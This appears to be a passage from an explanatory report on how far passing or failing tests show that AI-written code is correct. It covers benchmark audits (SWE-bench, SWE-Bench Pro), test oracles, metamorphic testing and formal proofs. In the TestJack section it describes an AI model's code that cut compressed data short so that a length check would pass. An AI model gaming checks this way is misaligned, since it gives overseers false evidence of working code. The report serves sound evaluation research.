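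To strengthen CodeContests, the developers made new inputs by altering old ones, such as by raising or lowering a number or swapping characters in a string. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. The share of passing solutions that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%. The 4% is two solutions out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%. In all, 46% of passing solutions were still faulty, mostly because they gave right answers but broke the contest's time or memory limits.

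These percentages are the share of passing code that is wrong, not *f*, the chance that wrong code passes. They depend on both *f* and how much of the tested code is wrong. With the stronger suite from the previous section, about one pass in six was false when 60% of the programs were correct. If only 10% were correct, 74% of the same suite's passes would be false. The AlphaCode audit is close to the worst case because it drew on up to a million attempts per problem from a model that is very weak by today's standards. A stronger model would produce fewer false passes on the same tests.

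A year later, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus to expand HumanEval's tests. The tool asks a language model for interesting inputs and then mutates them to produce many more. The resulting suite, HumanEval+, is 81 times the size of the original, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). It exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the old tests had passed, so models' scores fell. The EvalPlus researchers also produced a reduced version that they describe as similarly effective. It is 47 times smaller than HumanEval+, which makes it less than twice the size of the original suite. Most of the gain evidently came from a small number of well-chosen inputs, although finding them required generating a great many candidates.

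### False passes in repository work

Contest problems are short and self-contained, while SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI tool reads each report and writes a patch (a set of changes to the project's code), and the benchmark runs some of the project's tests on the patched code. A subset called SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that professional developers screened for OpenAI.

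Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 patches from three tools that had passed on those 500 tasks. The benchmark ran only the test files that the original human fix had modified. When they ran all the project's existing tests, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

The researchers next compared the behaviour of the AI's patches with that of the developers' own. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes on one patch and fails on the other. To rule out chance results, it runs each test 20 times on both versions. It found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. The researchers also tried CoverUp, an existing tool that writes tests to increase coverage, on 133 of the patches. CoverUp produced tests for 40 of them, none of which revealed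 a difference, while PatchDiff found a difference for 56 of the 133.

One of the differences was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point crashed with a message that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The AI's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the crash and the tests passed, but the library would now accept a point with an imaginary coordinate, an edge case that the check was there to reject.

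An AI's patch can differ from the developers' patch and still be correct, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 such patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the bug reports did not specify the intended behaviour. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and 6 fixed it only for some inputs. From this sample, they estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by a little over six percentage points. The estimate counts only definite errors, so the true share is higher if any of the undecided patches were wrong.

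*UTBoost* describes a related method, in which a language model writes extra tests for a task and two of the researchers review any case where an AI's patch and the developers' patch give different results. They found too few tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Of the patches that had passed, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong on those 23 Lite tasks, and 92 of 584 (15.7%) were wrong on the 26 Verified tasks. These rates cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they aren't comparable with the 11.0% above and don't apply to the benchmark as a whole. The paper's total of 345 wrongly passed patches includes some that passed because the benchmark's software misread the test logs.

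Other studies have found similar rates of wrong patches among those that pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of 251 patches from one AI agent, of which 12.75% were wrong despite passing. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that strengthened test suites, built in 2026 to catch plausible mistakes, rejected 19.71% of patches that had previously passed and lowered the top score from 78.80% to 62.20%. Many of the errors involve missed edge cases. Of 100 patches in *SWE-ABS* (2026) that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, 35 handled the main case but overlooked edge conditions.

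A rater judging a patch to a real project can reasonably start by guessing that about one pass in ten is false, if the tests are the project's own and nobody has strengthened them. The rate will be higher for a weak model or a thin test suite. It also varies by project, and Django and SymPy accounted for more than four fifths of the wrong patches that the UTBoost tests exposed.

Stricter tests reduce false passes but also reject some correct patches. In *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the AI-written suites that caught the most wrong patches caught 88.57% of them on average, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

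## The test-oracle problem

A test needs a correct answer as well as an input. The second premise, that the checks require what the task requires, assumes that someone or something can supply that answer. This is easy for the leap-year function, because anyone can look up whether 1900 was a leap year. But if the task is to write a route finder, and the program reports that the shortest drive between two distant towns is 412 km, few people could say whether that is right, so a rater would have execution output but nothing to compare it with.

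### Howden, Weyuker and the idea of an oracle

The term "test oracle" first appeared in work by William Howden in 1978, according to Barr and colleagues. In a 1981 passage quoted in DevelopSense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015), Howden described an oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking test output, such as a table, a value worked out by hand, a simulation, or an informal description of the requirements. He held that testing requires such a mechanism.

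Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) discusses programs whose correct output the tester doesn't know. This is a common problem, because people often write a program to find an answer they don't have. Davis and Weyuker proposed checking such a program against a pseudo-oracle, a second version that somebody else writes independently, perhaps in another programming language. If one route finder reports 412 km and the second reports 398, at least one of them is wrong. If both report 412, either both are right or both are wrong in the same way. Programmers can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found when their 27 versions of one program kept failing on the same inputs.

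The survey that Barr and colleagues published in 2015 gives the requirement a formal definition. Let *G* be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right, and let *a* be a record of what a tester did to the program and what came back. A real oracle *D* is sound if it accepts only right behaviour, and complete if it accepts all right behaviour:

$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a) \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$$

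An unsound oracle can produce false passes, and an incomplete one can produce false failures. In the second premise, "no less" requires soundness and "no more" requires completeness. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* says that a tool that simply tells you whether the program passed is a myth.

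A suite of sound checks can still give a false pass, as the leap-year suite did, because soundness concerns the verdicts, not the choice of inputs.

### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where the knowledge of the right result comes from.

A *specified* oracle comes from a formal specification, a statement of the required behaviour precise enough for a computer to evaluate. One early system, DAISTS, used rules about data structures such as a stack, a pile of items that a program adds to and removes from at the top. One rule was that pushing an item onto a stack that isn't full, then popping it off, gives back the original stack. The system ran both sides of the rule on test data and compared the results. But a broken stack on which push and pop both do nothing also satisfies this rule. Catching it takes another rule, for example that the top item after a push is the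 one just pushed. A specified oracle misses any fault its rules don't cover, and most programs have no formal specification. Programmers more often write partial specifications, as assertions inside the code. Barr and colleagues trace that idea to Alan Turing, who suggested that the developer should write the assertions and a separate tester should check them.

A *derived* oracle relies on other evidence about the program, such as its documentation, its past behaviour or another version of it. Examples include Weyuker's pseudo-oracle and regression testing, in which testers treat the previous version's results as correct and look for changes. Regression testing misses any fault the old version already had, and raises false alarms when the requester wanted the behaviour to change.

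Some tools infer rules from a program's runs. Daikon, the best known, starts with a large set of candidate rules and discards each one that a run violates. The candidate "every multiple of 4 is a leap year" would survive if the runs were of a correct function and covered only the years 1904 to 2096. The tool would then flag the correct answer for 2100 as an error. A person can remove bad rules, but in one study that the survey cites, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

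An *implicit* oracle needs no knowledge of the task. It checks for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash, a memory leak or a server that stops responding. Testers can therefore apply it to a very large number of inputs. In fuzzing, for example, a tool feeds random data to a program and reports whatever makes it crash. But a "no crash" check accepts any wrong answer from a program that keeps running. The faulty leap-year function passes it for every whole number, and so would a function that always returned False. A rater who opens a generated web page, sees no error messages and moves on has applied an implicit oracle.

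When nothing else is available, the oracle is *human*. Unlike an automated check, a person can draw on expectations and background knowledge that nobody has written down. But people are slow, and they miss what they can't see or don't understand. Barr and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged generated tests faster and more accurately when the tests contained text that resembled real language instead of random characters.

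### Metamorphic testing

Testers can sometimes test a program without knowing the right answer for any input. In a 1998 report, *Metamorphic Testing* (posted online in 2020), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed taking a test that seems to have passed and using its input and output to build another one. The tester needs a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the results of two or more runs must relate.

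For the route finder, the method goes like this:

1. Find a relation. If every road on the map is open in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B equals the shortest distance from B to A.
2. Run a first test. The program reports 412 km from A to B, and nobody knows whether that is right.
3. Build the follow-up test that the relation calls for, which here means asking for the route from B to A.
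4. Compare the two results. If the second is 420 km, the program is wrong somewhere, even though the tester still doesn't know the true distance. If it is also 412 km, the program has passed.

A faulty program can easily pass this kind of check. For example, a map has three towns, A, B and C. The direct road from A to B is 10 km, the road from A to C is 3 km and the road from C to B is 4 km, so the shortest route from A to B is 7 km, through C. A program that always takes the direct road when there is one reports 10 km from A to B and 10 km from B to A. Both answers are wrong, but they match, so the program satisfies the relation.

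A second relation catches this fault. The shortest distance from A to B can never be more than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. The faulty program reports 10, 3 and 4, and 10 is more than 3 plus 4. But a program that finds the right route and then doubles its length would report 14, 6 and 8, which satisfy both relations, as doubled distances would on any map. To catch that fault, the tester needs at least one known distance, such as the 3 km between A and C. Relations are most useful alongside a few ordinary tests with known answers.

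The relations don't have to be numerical. Barr and colleagues describe work on search engines, where a search for pages matching either of two queries should return at least as many results as a search for one of them alone. A rater could try this on any generated app with a search box, without knowing what is in its database. Researchers have also applied the method to language models, whose answers often have no single right form. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a project that collected 191 relations from the research literature. One is that paraphrasing the input should leave the output unchanged. The team used 36 of the relations to run about 560,000 tests on three models.

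Relations can be wrong too. On a map with one-way streets, the drive from A to B may well be longer than the drive back, so a correct route finder would fail the first test above. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) reports a subtler case in software that reads YAML, a text format for configuration files. An AI-written relation assumed that extra blank space at the end of a file never changes its meaning. It does when the file ends in a certain kind of text block with no final line break, so the test reported bugs in code that worked correctly.

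*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) identifies this as the method's lasting weakness, because people guess the relations, mine them from data or crowdsource them. It treats mathematical optimisation as an exception, because existing theory supplies a very large number of provably valid relations. A violation of one of these shows that the program doesn't match the stated problem.

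### The rater as an oracle

A rater who decides whether an output looks right is acting as a human oracle. *CrowdOracles* (Pastore, Mariani and Fraser, 2013) measured how well people do this. The paper starts from the fact that tools that write tests automatically can run a program and record what it returns, but can't determine whether the result is correct. If a faulty `sum` function always returns 0, the tool writes an assertion that 5 plus 3 is 0, and a person then has to compare that assertion with the documentation.

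The researchers gave this job to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a short Java test and could open the program's documentation with a click. For each assertion, the worker could accept it, answer that the documentation didn't settle whether it was correct, delete it, or replace it with a correct one. Workers earned 15 to 20 cents for each completed test.

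When anyone could take part, only 38% of the answers were right, and workers recognised 20% of the wrong assertions as wrong. The researchers then added a short entry test, and twenty workers who had passed it judged each assertion in two sets. The simple set had 50 assertions about Java's well-documented `Stack` class, into which the researchers had inserted faults. The hard set had seven assertions, drawn from real bugs in two open-source libraries with more complicated interfaces.

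| Qualified workers | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements that were correct | 897 of 1,000 (90%) | 96 of 140 (69%) |
| Wrong assertions that workers rejected | 371 of 428 (87%) | 43 of 55 (78%) |
| Right assertions that workers accepted | 526 of 572 (92%) | 53 of 85 (62%) |

Bayes' rule applies to a person's approval as it does to a passing suite. On these counts, one worker's approval multiplies the odds that an assertion is right by about seven in the simple set and about three in the hard set. The second figure is rough because it is based on only seven assertions.

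Asking more people helped only when the task was clear. Pastore and colleagues accepted a verdict only if at least 60% of the twenty workers agreed on it. In the simple set, this rule gave the right verdict on 47 of the 50 assertions and no verdict on the other three. In the hard set, it gave the right verdict on four of the seven assertions, the wrong verdict on two and no verdict on one. Raising the threshold to 90% still left one wrong verdict in the hard set and increased the number without a verdict to five.

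The main reason was poor documentation, which misled many workers in the same way. One test created a table with an "initial capacity" of 174 and asserted that its capacity was 3. That was correct, because this library uses the initial capacity only to estimate the space needed, but workers expected 174. Workers recognised in only 35% of their answers that the documentation was too thin to settle the question. A vague request can also lead professional raters to make the same mistake. An AI judge works from the same request and may misread it in different ways.

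Barr and colleagues mention a philosophical view that a human oracle can be perfect, because correctness is whatever the person judges it to be. That may fit someone who asks for a poster design and knows a good one on sight, but it is less apt for a rater, who is usually judging code that somebody else requested and has to work out what that person wanted.

A rater can also notice faults that a prepared check doesn't cover. DevelopSense distinguishes checking, the part of testing that a machine can do by itself, from testing in the wider sense of exploring and investigating. A check on the route finder's distance would pass even if the map were drawn upside down, but a person using the program would notice at once.

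### Machine-checked proofs

Another approach is to prove that the code is correct instead of testing it on a sample of inputs. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (2026), Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that benchmarks for AI-written code should require such proofs for at least some tasks.

Each task would come with a formal specification. For the leap-year function it could be:

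$$\text{for every year } y:\quad \texttt{is\_leap}(y) = \text{True} \iff (4 \mid y \text{ and } 100 \nmid y) \text{ or } 400 \mid y$$

(The bar means "divides", and the crossed bar means "does not divide".) The AI model would submit its code with a proof that the code meets the specification on every input. A small, trusted program would then check each step. The team uses Lean 4, a programming language with such a checker built in. Nobody could write a valid proof for the function that tests only for divisibility by 4, because 1900 is a counterexample.

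The main argument is that adding tests never closes the gap between passing the tests and being correct, because even a strengthened suite such as HumanEval+ is finite. Some properties are also beyond any testing procedure. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A proof checker avoids this obstacle because it only has to verify a supplied proof about one program.

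Java's standard binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range, once contained a fault. The code found the midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum, but on a very large list the sum exceeded the largest number the variable could hold. The fault survived for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough list.

A rater, however, needs only a good estimate of how likely the code is to be correct, not a guarantee for every input. A test suite that almost no wrong program passes would be nearly as useful as a proof. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that stronger tests close many practical gaps, and don't propose abandoning tests.

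They also tested how often models could supply the proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote Lean code for the 189 small tasks in the Verina benchmark. Each model then had up to 50 attempts to prove its own code correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove it wrong. Claude proved 29 of its programs correct (15%) and GPT-5.1 proved 35 (19%). Another 113 of Claude's programs and 101 of GPT-5.1's passed their tests but had no proof either way. On VeriBench, a harder benchmark of 153 tasks, each model proved one program correct.

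Neither model proved wrong any program that had passed its tests, and the team concedes that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. The experiment therefore shows how rarely these two models, both since superseded, could prove their code correct, but it provides no evidence that incorrect programs passed the tests.

The evidence for that comes from six real bugs in SWE-bench projects that the projects' own tests had missed. One was in SymPy's function for generating derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the input instead of the input itself. Given the list [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] as a derangement because that differs from the sorted list [0, 1] in both positions. The team wrote a short specification in Lean requiring every accepted candidate to differ from the input at every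 position. They proved that the repaired code meets it and the old code doesn't.

A single test on an unsorted list would have caught the same bug, but its writer would have had to guess that unsorted lists cause trouble. Writing the specification only requires knowing what a derangement is. However, the researchers wrote all six specifications after the bugs were known, and picked them from about twenty attempts. The cases show that short specifications (a median of 28 lines of Lean) can express real bugs, but not how often somebody would have written the right one in advance.

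A proof shows only that the code agrees with the formal specification, which may itself be wrong. If someone wrote "a year is a leap year exactly when 4 divides it", the faulty function would have a valid proof. A specification can also require too little. The one for derangements doesn't define which candidates the code must accept, so a function that rejected everything would satisfy it. The team left this out on purpose, to isolate the one bug. Another specification might describe a simpler machine than the real one. If it treated list positions as numbers of unlimited size, the faulty binary search would pass. The risk grows when the same AI model writes both the specification and the proof.

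A valid proof covers every input, so it settles the first and fourth premises. The second premise remains open, but it now applies to the specification instead of the checks.

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that a specification is easier to review than a test suite, though they don't claim that proofs remove this kind of error. A specification is a single written statement, so reviewers may disagree about whether it captures the intention but not about what it literally requires. With a test suite, they have to infer the intended rule from examples. The team wants human experts to review each specification once, when the benchmark is built, so that the review doesn't have to be repeated for every model that later attempts the task.

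That is a good answer for a benchmark, where many models attempt the same task, but it helps less with rating a one-off request. A person who asks for "a simple chess game" hasn't supplied a formal specification, and the rater would have to decide whether "simple" still includes castling and en passant before anyone could prove anything about the code.

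## Tests that encode the wrong specification

Without a formal specification, the tests are often the most exact description of what the code should do. But programmers usually write tests for a narrower purpose, such as confirming that a particular fix works, and those tests may not match what the requester asked for. That would break the second premise, that the tests require exactly what the task requires.

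### Four mismatches between test and task

A test can contradict the task description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description called for a single space but the hidden test required two. A solution therefore had to violate the description to pass.

A test can also require a detail that the task never mentions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a bug in the web framework Django that crashed a form's date field when someone submitted a very large year, month or day. The person who reported the bug asked only for the crash to stop, but the test requires the field to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A programmer who makes the field return whatever the user submitted, as it already does for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

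Some unstated details are fair to test. If every similar function in a project raises the same type of error on bad input, a careful programmer will follow that pattern without being told. In the Django case, following the existing pattern would have led to a different answer from the one the test required.

A third possibility is that the test checks less than the task asked for. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, found this in a task about saving compressed snapshots. The tests compared the length of the compressed data with a baseline but never decompressed it. One AI model's code simply cut the data short whenever it was too long. The comparison came out right, but the result was no longer a valid compressed file. (This code also breaks the fourth premise, because the model shaped it to pass that check.)

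Sometimes a test's inputs are wrong as well as its checks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from NodeBB, a program for running discussion forums. Users with an invitation were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so code that still required an email address could pass.

Finally, a test can record what existing code does instead of what it should do. The same post gives an example from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its "is not one of" operator did the same thing as its "is one of" operator. The developers later fixed this, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects false even though the right answer is true.

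Regression tests deliberately record existing behaviour, whether or not it is right, and what counts as right sometimes differs from person to person.

### When 1900 is a leap year

Spreadsheets store a date as a count of days. Lotus 1-2-3, an early spreadsheet program, included 29 February 1900 in its count, although 1900 was not a leap year. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that Excel adopted the same assumption so that it could share Lotus's date numbers and people could move worksheets between the two programs.

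Google Sheets instead treats 1900 correctly, as a non-leap year, and starts counting one day earlier than Excel, according to Google's *DateTimeRenderOption* reference page for programmers. Its date numbers therefore match Excel's from 1 March 1900 onwards.

| Date | Number in Excel | Number in Google Sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1900 | 1 | 2 |
| 28 February 1900 | 59 | 60 |
| 29 February 1900 | 60 | no such date |
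| 1 March 1900 | 61 | 61 |

Excel's critics call this extra day a bug. According to Microsoft's *SpreadsheetML Dates*, the company included it on purpose, and many existing files depend on it. One example in the document is a formula that displays "Due Today!" when today's date number is 39013, or 23 October 2006. If Microsoft removed the extra day, 39013 would mean 24 October and the formula would be a day late. Keeping the extra day affects only dates before March 1900, for which Excel gives the wrong day of the week.

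An early version of the Office Open XML file standard even made the behaviour compulsory. According to *Date Representation*, a program that uses this numbering "shall treat 1900 as though it was a leap year". David Wheeler wrote in a 2006 OASIS mailing-list discussion, *Rob Weir's article on Microsoft XML date problems*, that a rival standard, OpenFormula, did not require programs to get 1900 wrong.

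The test `assert is_leap(1900) == False` is therefore correct for the Gregorian calendar but wrong for a function that has to reproduce Excel's date numbers. Neither of the leap-year functions from the first section follows Excel's rule. The Gregorian one returns `False` for 1900, which Excel treats as a leap year, and the one that checks only for divisibility by 4 returns `True` for 2100, which Excel correctly treats as a common year. Code that follows Excel's rule needs an exception for 1900, and a rater who doesn't know the history would probably mark that exception as a mistake.

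Code should be rated against what the requester wanted. Someone who asks for a tool to read old Excel files presumably wants dates that match Excel's, while someone building a calendar of historical events wants the real ones. If the request is only "convert these date numbers", either reading may be reasonable, and failing a test on 1900 doesn't show that the code is wrong. The flipt case is clearer because it is hard to think of anyone who would want "is not one of" to mean "is one of", and the project's own developers changed that behavior.

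### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is especially prone to these mismatches because its tests come from the code changes that fixed each bug. Programmers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, often after a long discussion that the AI tool isn't given.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a first attempt to remove the unfair tasks. The company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated how likely each task's tests were to reject valid solutions, on a scale from 0 to 3, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. It removed the 61.1% of tasks whose tests were rated 2 or 3. Vague descriptions and other problems brought the share removed to 68.3%. One developer's objection was enough to remove a task, so the screening probably discarded some good tasks too. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from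 the remaining tasks.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI found that many of the remaining tasks were also flawed. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or description of at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

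OpenAI divides these into two main types. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow: they required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they were too wide: they checked for functionality the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other problems. Both main types reject correct code because they require something the task didn't state.

An example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. Python programmers can add type hints, short notes such as `a: str` that say what kind of value a variable holds. A user reported that pyreverse ignored these hints and asked for the diagram to show something like `a : String`. The developers' fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, and their new test file begins by importing it:

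```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The bug report doesn't mention that name. An AI model might solve the problem with a function called `read_type_hint`, or with no new function at all, and produce the diagram the user wanted. Python would still stop at the import line with the error "cannot import name 'get_annotation'", before running any tests in the file. The rater would see a failure even though no test had checked the diagram.

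The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, so tasks with unfair tests are bound to be overrepresented. If the 82 flawed tasks were the only ones, they would make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The true share is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the other 362 in this audit. Tests that models regularly pass are unlikely to be impossibly strict, but they may well be too lenient. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, cites an earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

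OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as nearly impossible. One of them, from Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from a later version of Django. When a test requires an unguessable detail, a pass may show that the model has already seen the answer, and an equally good solution from a model that hasn't seen it will fail.

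### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

In the same article, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark from Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's tasks and tests also come from the history of real projects, but human experts then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task and checked that the tests were relevant. These steps were not enough for many tasks.

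OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell whether a programmer could have worked out a missing detail. After several independent rounds, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

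The company sorts the flaws into four types:

- Overly strict tests insist on details of the code that the description doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests don't check the requested feature fully, so incomplete code can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

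The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Lenient tests are easier to overlook, probably partly because incomplete code that passes looks just like complete code, whereas a failure produces an error message that points to the disputed check. Even the higher figure may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

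Models can pass some "broken" tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of these 731 tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement.

Datacurve, a startup, had already audited the benchmark in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, its own benchmark. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and an AI judge assessed whether each solution worked. VentureBeat gives SWE-Bench Pro's error rates as 8.5% for accepting wrong code and 24% for rejecting correct code, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

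The 8.5% and 24% must be shares of all attempts, because they add up to 32.5% and the article also reports that about a third of all verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro were mistaken. They are not the chance that wrong code passes or that correct code fails, so a rater can't put them straight into Bayes' rule.

Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was launching a competitor to the benchmark it criticised. It published its data, which makes its findings easier to check. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tests as hand-written and designed to check what the code does instead of how it is written, which should reduce false failures. But Yao and colleagues also found weak tests in DeepSWE, which is the source of the snapshot task described above.

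Another DeepSWE task required a way to replace selected items in a list, including in reverse order. With this feature, `a[::-1] = a` should reverse the list `a`, turning [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1]. One model's code overwrote the items one at a time while still reading from the same list, so it would have produced [1, 2, 1]. The code passed because the official tests always took the new values from a separate list.

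Yao and colleagues looked for such cases by having an AI agent compare each passing solution with the task description and write new tests for anything the solution seemed to have missed. They kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second agent, working from the description alone, removed tests for behavior the description didn't require. Across five benchmarks, including DeepSWE and both of the SWE-bench versions above, 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. These verdicts depend on AI agents' reading of the description, and some people might not think the request included reversing a list into itself.

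The audits disagree about which kind of error is more common, partly because they examined different samples. OpenAI's audit of Verified started from failures and found strict tests, while Yao and colleagues started from passes, so they could find only lenient ones. Datacurve examined both passes and failures, and found almost three false failures for every false pass on SWE-Bench Pro. The LessWrong post, based on an analysis of 100 random tasks from the same benchmark using Anthropic's model Claude, called lenient tests the most common problem. The safest assumption for a rater is that both kinds are common in tests taken from real projects.

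### A missing function name

Even in very short exercises, correct code can fail because the description omits a detail. In MBPP, a collection of small Python problems, the tests call a function by name, but the descriptions leave the name out. If the description says to write a function that checks for leap years and the test calls `is_leap`, a correct function named `leap_year` will fail.

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, measured how adding the expected function name to each problem description affected the score of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The model made 128 attempts at each of 257 problems. Its Pass@128, the share of problems on which at least one attempt passed, rose from 12.45% (32 problems) with the original descriptions to 79.38% (204 problems) with the function names added. The tests and the model were the same in both runs.

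The model wrote new answers for the second run, so its earlier answers may have had errors besides the name. A function's name can also hint at what it should do. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 172 problems after so many attempts at each. Most of the apparent inability to program came from the model having no way of knowing the function's name.

The tests did not match the description, but a rater who read only one of the two would not have noticed. The tests had no obvious fault, and all the reference solutions passed them.

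### What a failure shows a rater

A failed test shows that the code did not satisfy one check on one run. It counts against the code only to the extent that the check follows from the task. Aggarwal and Hu point out that this makes overly strict tests harder to detect than overly lenient ones. One wrong program that passes proves that a suite is too lenient, but a failure alone doesn't show whether the program is wrong or the test unfairly rejected a correct one.

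Two AI judges checked each task for unfair tests. They read the task's description and tests, then answered whether every correct fix would pass if written by a competent developer who knew the project but had not seen the tests or the original fix. Both judges answered no for 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). In a trial on tasks whose quality was already known, the judges caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

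Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had originally failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Counting those patches as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to the score of each of the 30 best AI tools.

Some of those patches may be wrong, because a looser test can let faulty code through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. The 61% figure therefore probably overstates the share of rejected patches that were correct, but the difference between the two figures suggests that many were.

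A rater who sees a failure should find out which check failed and look for its basis in the request. In one task that OpenAI's developers approved in 2024, the user reports that a SymPy function crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test runs the function on exactly that text. Code that fails this test hasn't done what the user asked, unless the machine or the test setup was at fault. A failure over the wording of an error message that the user never mentioned is very weak evidence that the code doesn't work.

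If a regression test fails, the new code has probably broken something, unless the requester wanted the tested behaviour to change or the test treated a bug as correct behaviour, as in flipt.

When a rater compares two answers, one may pass and the other fail because the tests check a detail the request didn't state. The passing answer may have matched that detail by luck or from memory, so the rater should compare what the two programs do. The detail can still matter to the requester for reasons apart from the tests. For example, if other parts of a project already call a function by a certain name, code that uses a different name won't work there, and a careful programmer could have found the right name by reading the project.

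The number of failures can also be misleading. In the pylint example, one missing name prevents every test in the file from running. When none of twelve tests pass, the code may therefore have twelve separate faults or just one function name that differs from the one used in the tests.

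## Flaky tests and results that depend on the environment

The third premise is that the result would be the same where the code will be used. This holds for the leap-year function, but many programs are less predictable. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code, so a rater who sees a single run sees only one of the possible results.

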